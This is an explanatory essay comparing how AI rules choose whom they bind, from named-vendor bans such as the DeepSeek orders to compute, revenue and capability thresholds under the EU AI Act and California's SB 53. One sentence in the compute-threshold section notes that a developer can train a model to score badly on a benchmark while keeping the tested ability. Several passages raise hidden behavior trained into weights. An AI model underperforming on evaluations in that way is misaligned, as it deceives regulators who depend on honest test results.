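# Naming AI Vendors and Models or Setting Capability Triggers: How AI Rules Decide Whom They Bind

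## What makes an AI rule apply

Laws and policies on artificial intelligence bind only some models and companies. A government that wants safety tests for the most powerful AI does not want them for a spam filter, so the rule's drafters have to choose a trigger, a fact that separates the two. Drafters have used a vendor's name, the amount of computation that went into a model, what the model can do in tests, the revenue of the company behind it, and what a finished product has permission to do.

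The choice between naming AI vendors and models and setting capability triggers now matters for binding law. California enacted a statute for developers of the largest models in September 2025. The European Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date to start enforcing the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

### The parts of a rule

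Suppose a country requires any company that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations to test whether the model can break into a hospital's computer network, and to send the results to the health ministry. The ministry may change the threshold every January.

The trigger here is the amount of computation used in training. The target, meaning the party that has to act and that the ministry can fine, is the company. The duty is to test and report, and the updating procedure is the ministry's power to change the threshold each year. If an imaginary company, Alder, trains a model called Alder One with 3 × 10^25 operations, the model crosses the threshold, but the duty falls on Alder because the ministry can't fine a model.

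A rule's trigger can differ from its target in older fields too. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulation's Four Core Components* (2012), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, describes two versions of an air-pollution rule, one that caps emissions from each smokestack and one that caps the average across a whole facility. The facility is responsible for violations under both, but the facility-wide cap lets it offset high emissions from one stack with low emissions from another. People drafting AI rules face the same choice. A limit on each model would let Alder train twenty models just under the limit, whereas a limit on Alder's total training in a year would not.

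Coglianese's four components are the regulator, the target, the command and the consequences, with no separate place for updating. AI rules need one, because a threshold that singles out the leading models this year may soon include ordinary ones. Legislatures disagree about who should make the updates. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold itself. California's Department of Technology may only recommend changes, once a year from 2027, and a committee of the California Assembly (2025) reported that lawmakers had removed a stronger power for the Attorney General in response to opponents' concerns. A definition can also be written to update automatically. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a model or system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. This definition doesn't need amending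 as models improve, but applying it requires someone to keep ranking them.

### Models, versions and vendors

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, together with the program that runs them. Training adjusts the weights until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. A system is a model combined with an interface, instructions and often tools, and one model can be part of many systems. The EU AI Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

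A vendor is the company that supplies the model or system. The AI Act uses the term "provider". The definition, which Germany's Bundesnetzagentur (the federal network regulator) reproduces, includes a company that has someone else develop a model and then markets it under its own name, even free of charge.

Vendors constantly revise their products. A model version is one release with its own set of weights, and the product name doesn't reliably identify it because a vendor can change the weights and keep the name, or do the reverse. California's disclosure duty applies again to a "substantially modified version" of a large model, and the law leaves each large developer to explain in a published document how much change counts as substantial.

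Some vendors release open weights, which anyone can download, alter and run, and which the vendor cannot recall. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. The difference matters for rules because of fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Fine-tuning has usually cost far less than pre-training, the long first stage of training on a huge and varied body of data, so a small company can adapt someone else's open-weight model to a specialized task. Inference is running a finished model, which happens each time it answers a user.

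Computation, or compute, is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP per second is a speed, while total FLOP is an amount. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, but ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need less than twelve days.

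### Five triggers

An identity-based rule applies because of who the vendor is or which product it sells. The US Department of Defense used this kind of trigger in 2026 when it designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Some AI rules apply to any model whose training took more than a set number of operations (a compute threshold), and others to any model with a specified ability (a capability threshold). The EU AI Act uses both. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model comes under the stricter rules if technical tools, including benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), show that it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

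A developer-size trigger depends on the company's finances. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps its heaviest duties for developers of very large models if they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The remaining trigger is an affordance, which is something a deployed system has the permission and equipment to do, such as run code, spend money or reach the internet. Affordances are easy to confuse with capabilities. For example, a virtual assistant that reminds its user of friends' birthdays and one that can buy products could both run on the same model, and disconnecting the second assistant's payment account would make it much more like the first. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) compares these two assistants and treats the difference as one of capabilities.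 The existing rule closest to an affordance trigger is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, which concerns automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

Statutes often stack these triggers. Schuett recommends doing so, on the ground that each added element narrows the rule towards the risk.

### Why rules use proxies

Regulators use compute as a proxy, a quantity they can measure and that tends to go along with the thing they care about. Law often relies on proxies, and Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, uses the driving age to explain how they work. Legislators want only responsible people to drive, so they bar anyone under sixteen. They know when they choose the number that some fifteen-year-olds would drive carefully and plenty of adults do not. On Schauer's account, the age limit is a rule because officials follow it even when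 it gives the wrong result. An official who instead judges each driver's maturity is using the age as a rule of thumb.

Schauer thinks that lawyers often overstate certainty and predictability as reasons to accept a rule's known mistakes. He concentrates instead on power, since a rule settles who decides. A police officer who may ticket only drivers above 55 miles an hour has little discretion, while one with orders to "ensure safe driving" has a great deal. Similarly, a fixed number in an AI statute keeps the choice of whom to bind with the legislature, while a mandate to cover "dangerous models" gives much of that choice to an agency.

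A rule can be over-inclusive, covering cases that do not pose the risk, or under-inclusive, missing cases that do. We can compare the hospital rule with one that simply names Alder by applying both to four imaginary models.

| Model and vendor | Training compute (FLOP) | Can it break into a hospital network? | Rule set at 10^25 FLOP | Rule naming Alder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder One, a general assistant (Alder) | 3 × 10^25 | Yes | Covers it, correctly | Covers it, correctly |
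| Birch Film, a video generator (Birch) | 2 × 10^25 | No | Over-inclusion | Leaves it out, correctly |
| Cedar Probe, fine-tuned for hacking (Cedar, a start-up) | 4 × 10^23 | Yes | Under-inclusion | Under-inclusion |
| Alder Notes, a meeting summariser (Alder) | 1 × 10^22 | No | Leaves it out, correctly | Over-inclusion |

Both rules miss Cedar Probe, but they differ in whom they burden needlessly. A test of hacking ability would sort all four models correctly if the test worked and somebody thought to run it on a start-up's product. A model like Cedar Probe is plausible. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes MegaSyn, a specialised drug-discovery tool. When its search was reversed to favour toxicity instead of avoiding it, the tool produced tens of thousands of candidate poisons in less than six hours, including known chemical agents.

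Officials can more easily correct a rule that covers too much than one that covers too little. Schauer gives the example of a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" rule. Admitting a well-behaved guide dog narrows the rule a little, while using it to turn away bears and pigs extends it, which looks more like making new law. Schauer adds that this depends on whether one thinks it is worse to use power wrongly or to wrongly fail to use it. By the same reasoning, an agency could fairly comfortably exempt Birch Film but would want express authority before applying the rule to Cedar Probe.

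### The California report on thresholds

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on large models, and asked a group of academics for advice on what to do instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) devotes a chapter to the choice of trigger. It defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. American law has many thresholds. Banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve, and businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties. All thresholds are crude, because most risks rise gradually but a threshold takes effect at a single point.

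Bommasani and colleagues distinguish four kinds by what they measure:

- a property of the developer, such as its number of employees
- the cost of making the model, in compute or in money
- a property of the model, such as its score at finding software vulnerabilities
- the model's impact, such as how many commercial users depend on it

This list includes size, compute and capability, but not naming. Affordances appear only in a remark that the type of use matters as well as the amount.

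Bommasani and colleagues advise matching the threshold to the rule's purpose by default. For example, a state that wants to spare start-ups should use headcount or revenue, while one that fears misuse of a particular ability should use test results for that ability. Practical considerations can favor a different threshold. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but learns test results only once the model exists and learns about users even later. A duty about handling training data is therefore hard to impose if the company finds out after release that the rule covers it. Quantities also differ in how hard they are to measure and whether an outsider can check them. On outside checking, they cite a New York AI rule that let companies determine for themselves whether it covered them, which was followed by widespread "null compliance."

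They have reservations about general measures of company size, because DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, built highly influential models, while a corporate giant in another industry may only be trying AI out. They would not use compute alone either, and think it may work best as an easy-to-apply first filter. They think test results and real-world impact fit the purpose of safety policy better, but it is unsettled which tests to trust, and a developer that releases open weights may not know who uses them. Whatever the metric, they want lawmakers to be able to change its threshold or replace the metric altogether.

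California followed this advice in part. A California Assembly committee wrote that SB 53 sought to implement the report's recommendations, and the law's yearly review weighs early determination, simplicity and outside verification. However, the law's trigger combines compute and revenue, the two kinds of measure the academics had the most reservations about. Combining them answers one objection, because it excludes companies that have enormous revenue but train no giant model, such as a supermarket chain. It does not address small companies with dangerous models, and the legislature conceded in the statute's opening findings that such companies might call for further legislation.

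### A named company and a company above a size

SB 53 uses size thresholds and names no companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number of companies under the law at roughly five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which can make the rule look like a list of names. But the group can change without a new vote. A newcomer comes under the heavier duties when its revenue and training runs pass the two thresholds, and a company drops out if its revenue falls far enough. A rule that names a company still binds it after it has shrunk, and never applies to an identical rival.

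Schauer uses this difference to separate rules from commands: "There are no rules for particulars." On that view, an order against one vendor is closer to a command. The distinction blurs a little in practice, because an order that names Alder is particular about companies but general about products. It covers every model Alder sells, including future ones. An order that names Alder One is particular about both.

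Rules that set criteria can also end up naming models. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission must publish and update a list of the models that fall under the AI Act's stricter tier. It may also place a model in that tier on its own initiative, using criteria in an annex, and the provider can ask for reassessment after six months. Conversely, an official who bans a vendor will normally give a reason, such as foreign ownership or a poor security record, that could apply to others. Naming and setting criteria therefore differ in degree, depending on whether the name follows from a published test, whether the company can contest the result, and whether the same test would also cover its rival.

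### Where the positions part

People can agree on every row of the table above and still favour different triggers, because they expect different things to go wrong. Some worry that when Alder replaces Alder One with Alder Two, the rule may not cover the new model and may go on binding a product that nobody uses. Others worry that Alder might evade the rule by renaming the model, moving it to a subsidiary or stopping training just below the threshold. If only Alder can measure a trigger, the ministry has to rely on Alder's word. Lawyers ask whether a government may single out Alder while leaving an equally capable competitor alone. Part of the dispute is empirical, because several of these triggers are now in force and companies and regulators have begun to act on them.

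## The case for naming vendors and models

Governments have named DeepSeek more often than any other AI vendor. The Chinese company's free chatbot app spread around the world after it released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and governments soon began to bar their staff from using the app. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) lists such bans at the US Department of Defense, at NASA and in several American states. It also lists bans by governments elsewhere, among them Canada, Australia, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and in Europe the Czech Republic, Denmark, Belgium and the Netherlands.

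### Risks that come from the vendor

Suppose that Alder, the imaginary company from the hospital example, and a foreign rival called Elm sell assistants that run on identical weights and so score the same on every capability test. Alder stores its users' conversations on domestic servers, but Elm stores them in a country whose intelligence services can demand them. A civil servant who pastes a draft budget into Elm's assistant takes a risk that no test of the model would reveal, because the risk comes from where the servers are and which government can give orders to their owner.

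The official reasons for banning DeepSeek mostly follow this argument. Stephanie Foster, the head of Australia's Home Affairs department, cited the company's extensive data collection and a foreign government's power over that data, according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*. The Florida Department of Financial Services' *Chief Financial Officer Directive 2025-01* (2025) lists what the service collects, including downloaded files and users' keystroke patterns. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) added in 2026 that Chinese law gives intelligence agencies wide authority to access private companies' infrastructure. These officials' argument is about what Beijing could demand, so they do not have to show that anyone there has read a prompt. The facts behind it are also easy to check, since under DeepSeek's own privacy policy, users' prompts and files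 are stored on computers in China, as Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026) notes.

Dependence on a foreign supplier is another reason to look at the vendor. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party made this argument in a joint report in November 2026, using the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE as their precedent. A House committee warned about the two companies' equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The two committees expect the same with AI. They point out that new Chinese licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best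 models. A capability test doesn't measure this risk, and if anything, a high score makes a cheap model more tempting.

The committees also argue that a company which adopts a model takes on its developer's priorities, and that ordinary evaluations may miss the resulting behavior. There is less public evidence for this claim. DHS wrote only that DeepSeek's models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities," and the specific flaws it cited were in the company's iPhone app. Hidden behavior is also a property of the model, unlike the location of a server, so a better test could in principle find it. Naming the vendor is a substitute until such a test is trusted.

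### How a named ban works

The DHS order against DeepSeek rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which created a council of officials to judge whether particular government suppliers endanger national security. According to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), the procedure starts with a referral, which can come from outside the government. The council reviews public and non-public information and makes a recommendation. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Department of Defense for defense agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The procedure isn't specific to AI or to China. In an earlier order, covered in PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, the intelligence director excluded Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company.

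The DeepSeek order requires agencies to stop buying the company's products and to immediately remove the ones they have (Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI*, 2026). An agency that wants to keep a product has 60 days to request an exception in writing, with a compelling justification such as harm to a critical function. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, approves or refuses the request. The order does not apply to national security systems.

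The order has a release date of 24 July 2026, but DHS did not publish it until 20 October. If the 60-day window for exceptions began on the release date, it closed four weeks before the public notice. DHS did not explain in the notice how to count the 60 days.

According to the law firm PilieroMazza, a contractor may not supply or use anything from an excluded source when performing a federal contract, and must check the government's contracting website for relevant orders while the work continues.

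Australia needed fewer steps. Under its protective security rules, the secretary of Home Affairs can issue a direction that the head of every government body must follow, after taking advice from technical agencies, according to the Australian Government. Secretary Foster issued the DeepSeek direction on 4 February 2025, and 17 days later the department issued another against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs restricted DeepSeek earlier, on 31 January, with an order that binds operators of critical infrastructure as well as government agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Affairs adopted order blocking use of DeepSeek products*. In the United States, the governors of Texas, New York and Virginia restricted DeepSeek on state devices without waiting for their legislatures.

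Italy used data-protection law instead. On 30 January 2025 its privacy regulator, the Garante, ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. South Korea used both approaches. Its foreign, trade and defense ministries blocked DeepSeek on their own computers in February 2025 (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). That same month, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea at the privacy regulator's urging, and it restored them in April after revising its privacy terms.

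The Italian and South Korean privacy regulators named DeepSeek, but they were applying laws that cover any company that handles personal data in the same way. DeepSeek can therefore comply by changing its practices, which is easier than changing the country whose law it obeys.

### What the wording covers

The name "DeepSeek" can refer to a company, an app, a hosted service or a set of weights, so what a ban covers depends on the rest of its wording. The US Congress wrote two different scopes into the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025.

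AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* binds the Department of Defense and its contractors. It covers "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek." It also extends to High Flyer, DeepSeek's owner, and to companies that High Flyer funds, supports or holds at least a 20 percent stake in. The Secretary of Defense had 30 days to require removal, and may grant waivers case by case for research, testing, counterterrorism and critical missions.

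Section 6604, on the intelligence agencies, is narrower. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* covers "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service." Its 60-day deadline is only for the Director of National Intelligence to write removal standards, and the section sets no date for the removal itself. An intelligence agency that ran downloaded DeepSeek weights inside its own software could argue that it was using neither a DeepSeek application nor a DeepSeek service, an argument the Pentagon could not make under section 1532.

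The Australian state of Victoria chose a different scope. The Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* covers whatever DeepSeek supplies "directly or indirectly," including through any "predecessor, successor, parent, subsidiary, or affiliate companies." But it exempts open-source language models that run locally on a government system, if the entire codebase is open to inspection and suitable safeguards are in place. The exemption fits the argument about data, because a model on Victoria's own server need not send anything to China. The codebase condition is harder to apply, because DeepSeek has published weights and the code to run them but not its training data, and reading the code reveals little about what the weights will do.

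| Rule | DeepSeek's own app | Downloaded weights on a government server | Another company's product built on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 6604 (US intelligence agencies) | Covered | Unclear | Unclear |
| Section 1532 (US Department of Defense) | Covered | Covered | Covered, if the AI inside still counts as DeepSeek's |
| Victoria | Covered | Exempt, on conditions | Unclear |
| DHS order (US civilian agencies) | Covered | Covered | Covered expressly |

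The DHS order is the most recent of the four and has the widest scope, since it names "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations." The early bans dealt with an app on civil servants' phones, but by late 2026 officials were more worried about DeepSeek models inside other companies' software.

### Newer Chinese developers

At the end of 2026, the bans on government use still single out DeepSeek. Taiwan's order and Australia's direction remain in force, and the DHS order filled the largest gap in the American rules. Private businesses and individuals in the United States may still use DeepSeek.

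Officials have named other Chinese developers, but mainly in warnings. When the two House committees opened their investigation in April 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) listed Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax alongside DeepSeek. In September, three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of malicious distillation, or secretly collecting the outputs of American models on a huge scale to train their own. The DHS order did not cite that advisory and banned only one of the six companies.

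Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the company but does not stop Americans from using its models. According to the House committees, the US standards institute NIST called Zhipu's newest model the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date. But the order that required federal civilian agencies to delete DeepSeek in October does not mention Zhipu.

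### Speed, certainty and cost

Supporters say named bans are quick. Taiwan acted eleven days after R1's release and Australia acted after fifteen. In *EO 46*, Virginia's Governor told state employees and contractors to delete DeepSeek's apps by 12 February. Officials can issue such orders without defining a dangerous capability or waiting for someone to build a test. But the speed depends on the legal procedure. The American supply-chain order came a year and a half after R1's release and became public three months after that.

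Naming products also makes it clear which ones a rule covers. A manager can check whether a phone has the DeepSeek app without knowing anything about machine learning. Western Australia stated that its position on DeepSeek does not extend to other products (WA Government, 2025). It gave its agencies until 19 February 2025, fifteen days after the national direction, to report that they had complied.

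The claim that bans on named vendors and models are easy to comply with holds for apps but is much weaker for model weights. An IT department can block an app or a website centrally, but a model inside a supplier's product may carry no label. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes third-party products as a major tracking challenge. Freshfields, a law firm, warns that section 1532 requires contractors to look into the origins and ownership of the AI they use. Complying with even a short list of names can therefore require an extensive inventory. In Belgium, federal services had to submit full lists of their AI tools for an analysis in June 2025, before the minister banned DeepSeek that September.

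### Equally risky products with other names

The main objection to a named ban is that the reasons for it nearly always apply to products it leaves out. DHS's central argument is that DeepSeek's servers are in China and that Chinese agencies can access them. That argument would also apply to any other chatbot hosted in China, so a civil servant could comply with the ban by switching to one of those and be no safer.

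The Queensland Government seems to have noticed the problem almost at once. Its *DeepSeek products, applications and web services policy* (2025) took effect in February 2025, and the state replaced it the same month with a general policy on restricted applications, products and web services. Under a policy like that, officials can list DeepSeek by name and add other names without writing a new policy.

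CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do, and wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment of each advanced one within 72 hours of its release. If the department could keep to that schedule, bans on named vendors and models would lose some of their speed advantage. However, the proposal still filters first by nationality, since only Chinese systems would get the assessment.

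### Bans by country of control

Defenders of identity-based rules can answer the objection by naming the country instead of the company. Section 1532 already does this in part. Besides the mandatory DeepSeek ban, it required the Secretary of Defense to consider guidance against AI from any "covered artificial intelligence company" that the Secretary finds to be a national security risk. A company qualifies if it is on certain US trade-restriction or military-company lists, is based in a covered nation, or is under such a nation's unmitigated ownership, control or influence. The covered nations include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu all fit the definition because they are based in China. Unlike the DeepSeek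 ban, however, a ban on any of them requires a decision by the Secretary.

The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill from June 2025, would do more. According to Congress Docket's *To protect the United States Government from foreign adversary AI*, the federal supply-chain council would have 60 days to list AI that a foreign adversary produced or developed. The White House budget office would publish the list, and the council would update it at least every 180 days. An owner could get a product removed by certifying that no foreign adversary made it, if the council agreed. John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee, welcomed the DHS order in October 2026 and said that his bill would extend it to all foreign-adversary models. Congress had still not passed the bill. Lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills in early 2025 to keep DeepSeek and other Chinese models off state devices,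 according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

A country rule covers the civil servant who switches from one Chinese chatbot to another. It also makes the trigger match the stated reason much better, because Chinese law applies to every company in China. But it is more over-inclusive. It would ban a small Chinese translation model that runs offline on a laptop and sends no data anywhere, unless someone granted a waiver. The rule is also harder to apply in borderline cases, since an official can look up where a company is based but needs an investigation to establish who controls it. It also can't cover a domestic vendor, so the Department of Defense had to name Anthropic, an American company, when it designated the company a supply-chain risk.

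### A Chinese model on an American server

Open weights are the hardest test for the control argument, and Airbnb is a good example. The company runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. An assistant built on them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb told the House committees that it had paid Alibaba nothing and had no commercial agreement with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

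The case for naming Alibaba is much weaker here. The committees themselves accept that user data is much less likely to go straight to China when the models run on American servers, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese officials could order Alibaba to hand over all its data, but that would not include Airbnb's conversations. Alibaba also cannot switch off a copy of its model that Airbnb has already downloaded.

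Companies that use open weights still depend on the developer, though less heavily. Airbnb can keep its copy indefinitely but has no guarantee of a better one next year. DoorDash, the food-delivery company, told the committees that it had deployed at least 25 families of Chinese models, and that one of them, built into a larger system, might take six months to replace. Anything Alibaba trained into the weights also stays there, at least until someone trains it out. A country rule covering open weights therefore has to rest on dependence and hidden behavior, and the evidence of hidden behavior is the weakest part of the public record.

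Such a rule would also need a way to decide whose model is whose. After Airbnb fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen on its own support cases, both companies have helped to develop the result, and section 1532 does not define "developed." Ownership is even harder to decide when a model has been rehosted or renamed.

No ban on government use could have prevented the attacks that are the committees' most alarming example. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. South Korean ministries had blocked DeepSeek on their own computers more than a year and a half earlier. The attacker needed only the weights of a model that was good enough at hacking, and that model could have come from any country.

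## The case for training-compute thresholds

A compute threshold covers any model whose training took enough operations, whoever made it, whereas a rule that names DeepSeek or China misses equally capable models from elsewhere. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for such a threshold in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They call compute "a very crude proxy for risk," but argue that governments need an inexpensive way to decide which models to examine and that compute is the best one available.

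### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate the compute for a training run from two numbers that it chooses in advance. The first is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that make up a model's weights. The second is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text (often parts of words) that the model processes in training. For language models, the usual approximation is

C = 6 × N × D

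where C is compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The 6 comes from the work that each parameter does on each token. When the model makes a prediction, it multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the result to a sum, which is two operations. Working backward from the error to find out how the parameter should change takes about four more. Some models use only part of their parameters for any one token, and for these N counts only the active ones.

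Take a model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 10 percent below the EU's threshold of 10^25. However, the formula has counted only pre-training. Developers then put the model through post-training, which includes fine-tuning and practice on tasks with feedback. If post-training accounts for 15 percent of the total, the 9 × 10^24 is the other 85 percent, and the total is

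9 × 10^24 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP

which is over the threshold.

The same model can fall above or below a compute threshold, depending on which computation the law counts. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the research linking compute to performance uses pre-training compute. Many downstream companies also fine-tune the same model, and each would have to measure and report again if fine-tuning counted. Heim and Koessler thought excluding it would make little difference, because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. That holds for most models, but if pre-training used 90 percent of the threshold, any post-training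 above a ninth of the pre-training compute takes the model over.

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training, though left out of the compute count, can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They suggest that regulators allow for this by considering what finished products such as ChatGPT can do when they choose the threshold, and perhaps setting it about ten times lower as a margin for better techniques.

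### From compute to risk

The argument that compute tracks risk has three steps. First, researchers have found that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts data, falls in regular patterns called scaling laws as training compute rises. Second, models with lower loss tend to be more capable at practical tasks. Third, more capable models pose more risk, because they are more useful to criminals and because more people rely on them, so their mistakes do more harm.

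Heim and Koessler accept that all three correlations are imperfect. On a few tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly as loss gradually falls. The third correlation, between a model's abilities and the harm it does, is the weakest. The harm from a model that is good at hacking depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps defenders as much as attackers, and how well hospitals and banks cope with an attack. Testing the model's abilities would avoid relying on the first two correlations but not the third.

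Heim and Koessler's case for compute depends heavily on its practical advantages. A company can train a model to do badly on a benchmark while keeping the ability it is meant to measure. It can't cut training compute so easily without losing ability, because with the same algorithms, a model trained on less compute will usually be less capable and so less dangerous. Better algorithms weaken the link between compute and capability over time, but Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary technical progress rather than evasion.

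Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, makes a simpler argument based on past models. Smaller models sometimes beat larger ones, but the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. If new dangers appear first in the most advanced models, a regulator can find those models by looking for the largest training runs, even if compute does not accurately rank the less advanced ones.

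### Knowing before training ends

As the California report noted, a developer can estimate compute before it has a model to test. For example, Heim and Koessler note that if a company knows a run will cross the threshold, it can protect the weights from theft during training. By the time a rule based on test results applied, a thief would have had months to copy them. Companies also have their own reasons to estimate compute accurately, since a large run can occupy tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars.

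Outsiders can check compute more easily than a model's abilities. One Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. The pre-training run in the example would take 5,000 of them more than nine weeks, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. A cloud company that rents out the chips can see how many a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the training data or the model's design.

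Training with more compute also costs more. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for the final training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26. A high threshold therefore exempts most academics and small start-ups without a revenue test. This protection weakens as chips get cheaper and smaller companies can afford the same amount of compute.

The European Commission chose compute for similar reasons when it had to decide which models count as general-purpose. According to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it is not feasible to list every ability such a model must have. Compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in one figure that providers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission therefore treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP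 and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. It allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that used 10^24 FLOP but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

### Light duties for a crude measure

Heim and Koessler argue that because compute is easy to measure but only loosely tied to risk, crossing a compute threshold should mainly trigger duties that are light or that a regulator can later lift, such as notifying the government and testing the model. The test results would then determine which safeguards the company needs. A few precautions, such as strong security, could start at the compute threshold, as long as the company can drop them if the model turns out to be harmless.

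Regulators in other fields already use thresholds to decide what needs closer scrutiny. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the risks they pose to society. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before carrying out a full ecological risk assessment. Heim and Koessler think that most AI rules should not depend on compute. Discrimination in hiring, for instance, depends on how an employer uses a model, and copyright infringement can involve models of any size.

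The American rule closest to this design was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies had to tell the government about models they were training or planning to train with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the weights and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order did not require them to run such tests or secure the weights, though a company with nothing to report would have looked irresponsible. By July 2024, no company had officially reported a model above the threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California later used the same threshold in SB 53.

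The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Heim and Koessler were unsure that it made sense. Specialized biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover many more developers. Data quality also matters much more for these tools, and there is less research on how they improve with scale. Compute is therefore a weaker filter for a tool like MegaSyn, the drug-discovery system that produced candidate poisons, than for a chatbot.

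Biden's general threshold was ten times higher than the EU's. In 2024 almost every existing model fell below it, so it mainly covered the next generation, whose abilities nobody had yet seen. The EU's threshold also covered the leading models of the time, including GPT-4. A higher threshold burdens fewer companies but is more likely to miss a dangerous model. Heim and Koessler would generally set the threshold higher when the duties are stricter.

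### The EU's presumption

A model above the AI Act's 10^25 training-compute threshold is only presumed to belong in the stricter tier, which the Act calls "systemic risk." The legal test is whether the model has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission reads this test as a bar that rises as the best models improve, whereas the 10^25 figure stays the same until the Commission changes it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to updating the figure, although tens of models would probably pass it within months.

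The Commission can specify in further legislation which benchmarks and other tools to use for judging capability. Until it does, compute is the only quantity that creates the presumption for a newly trained model.

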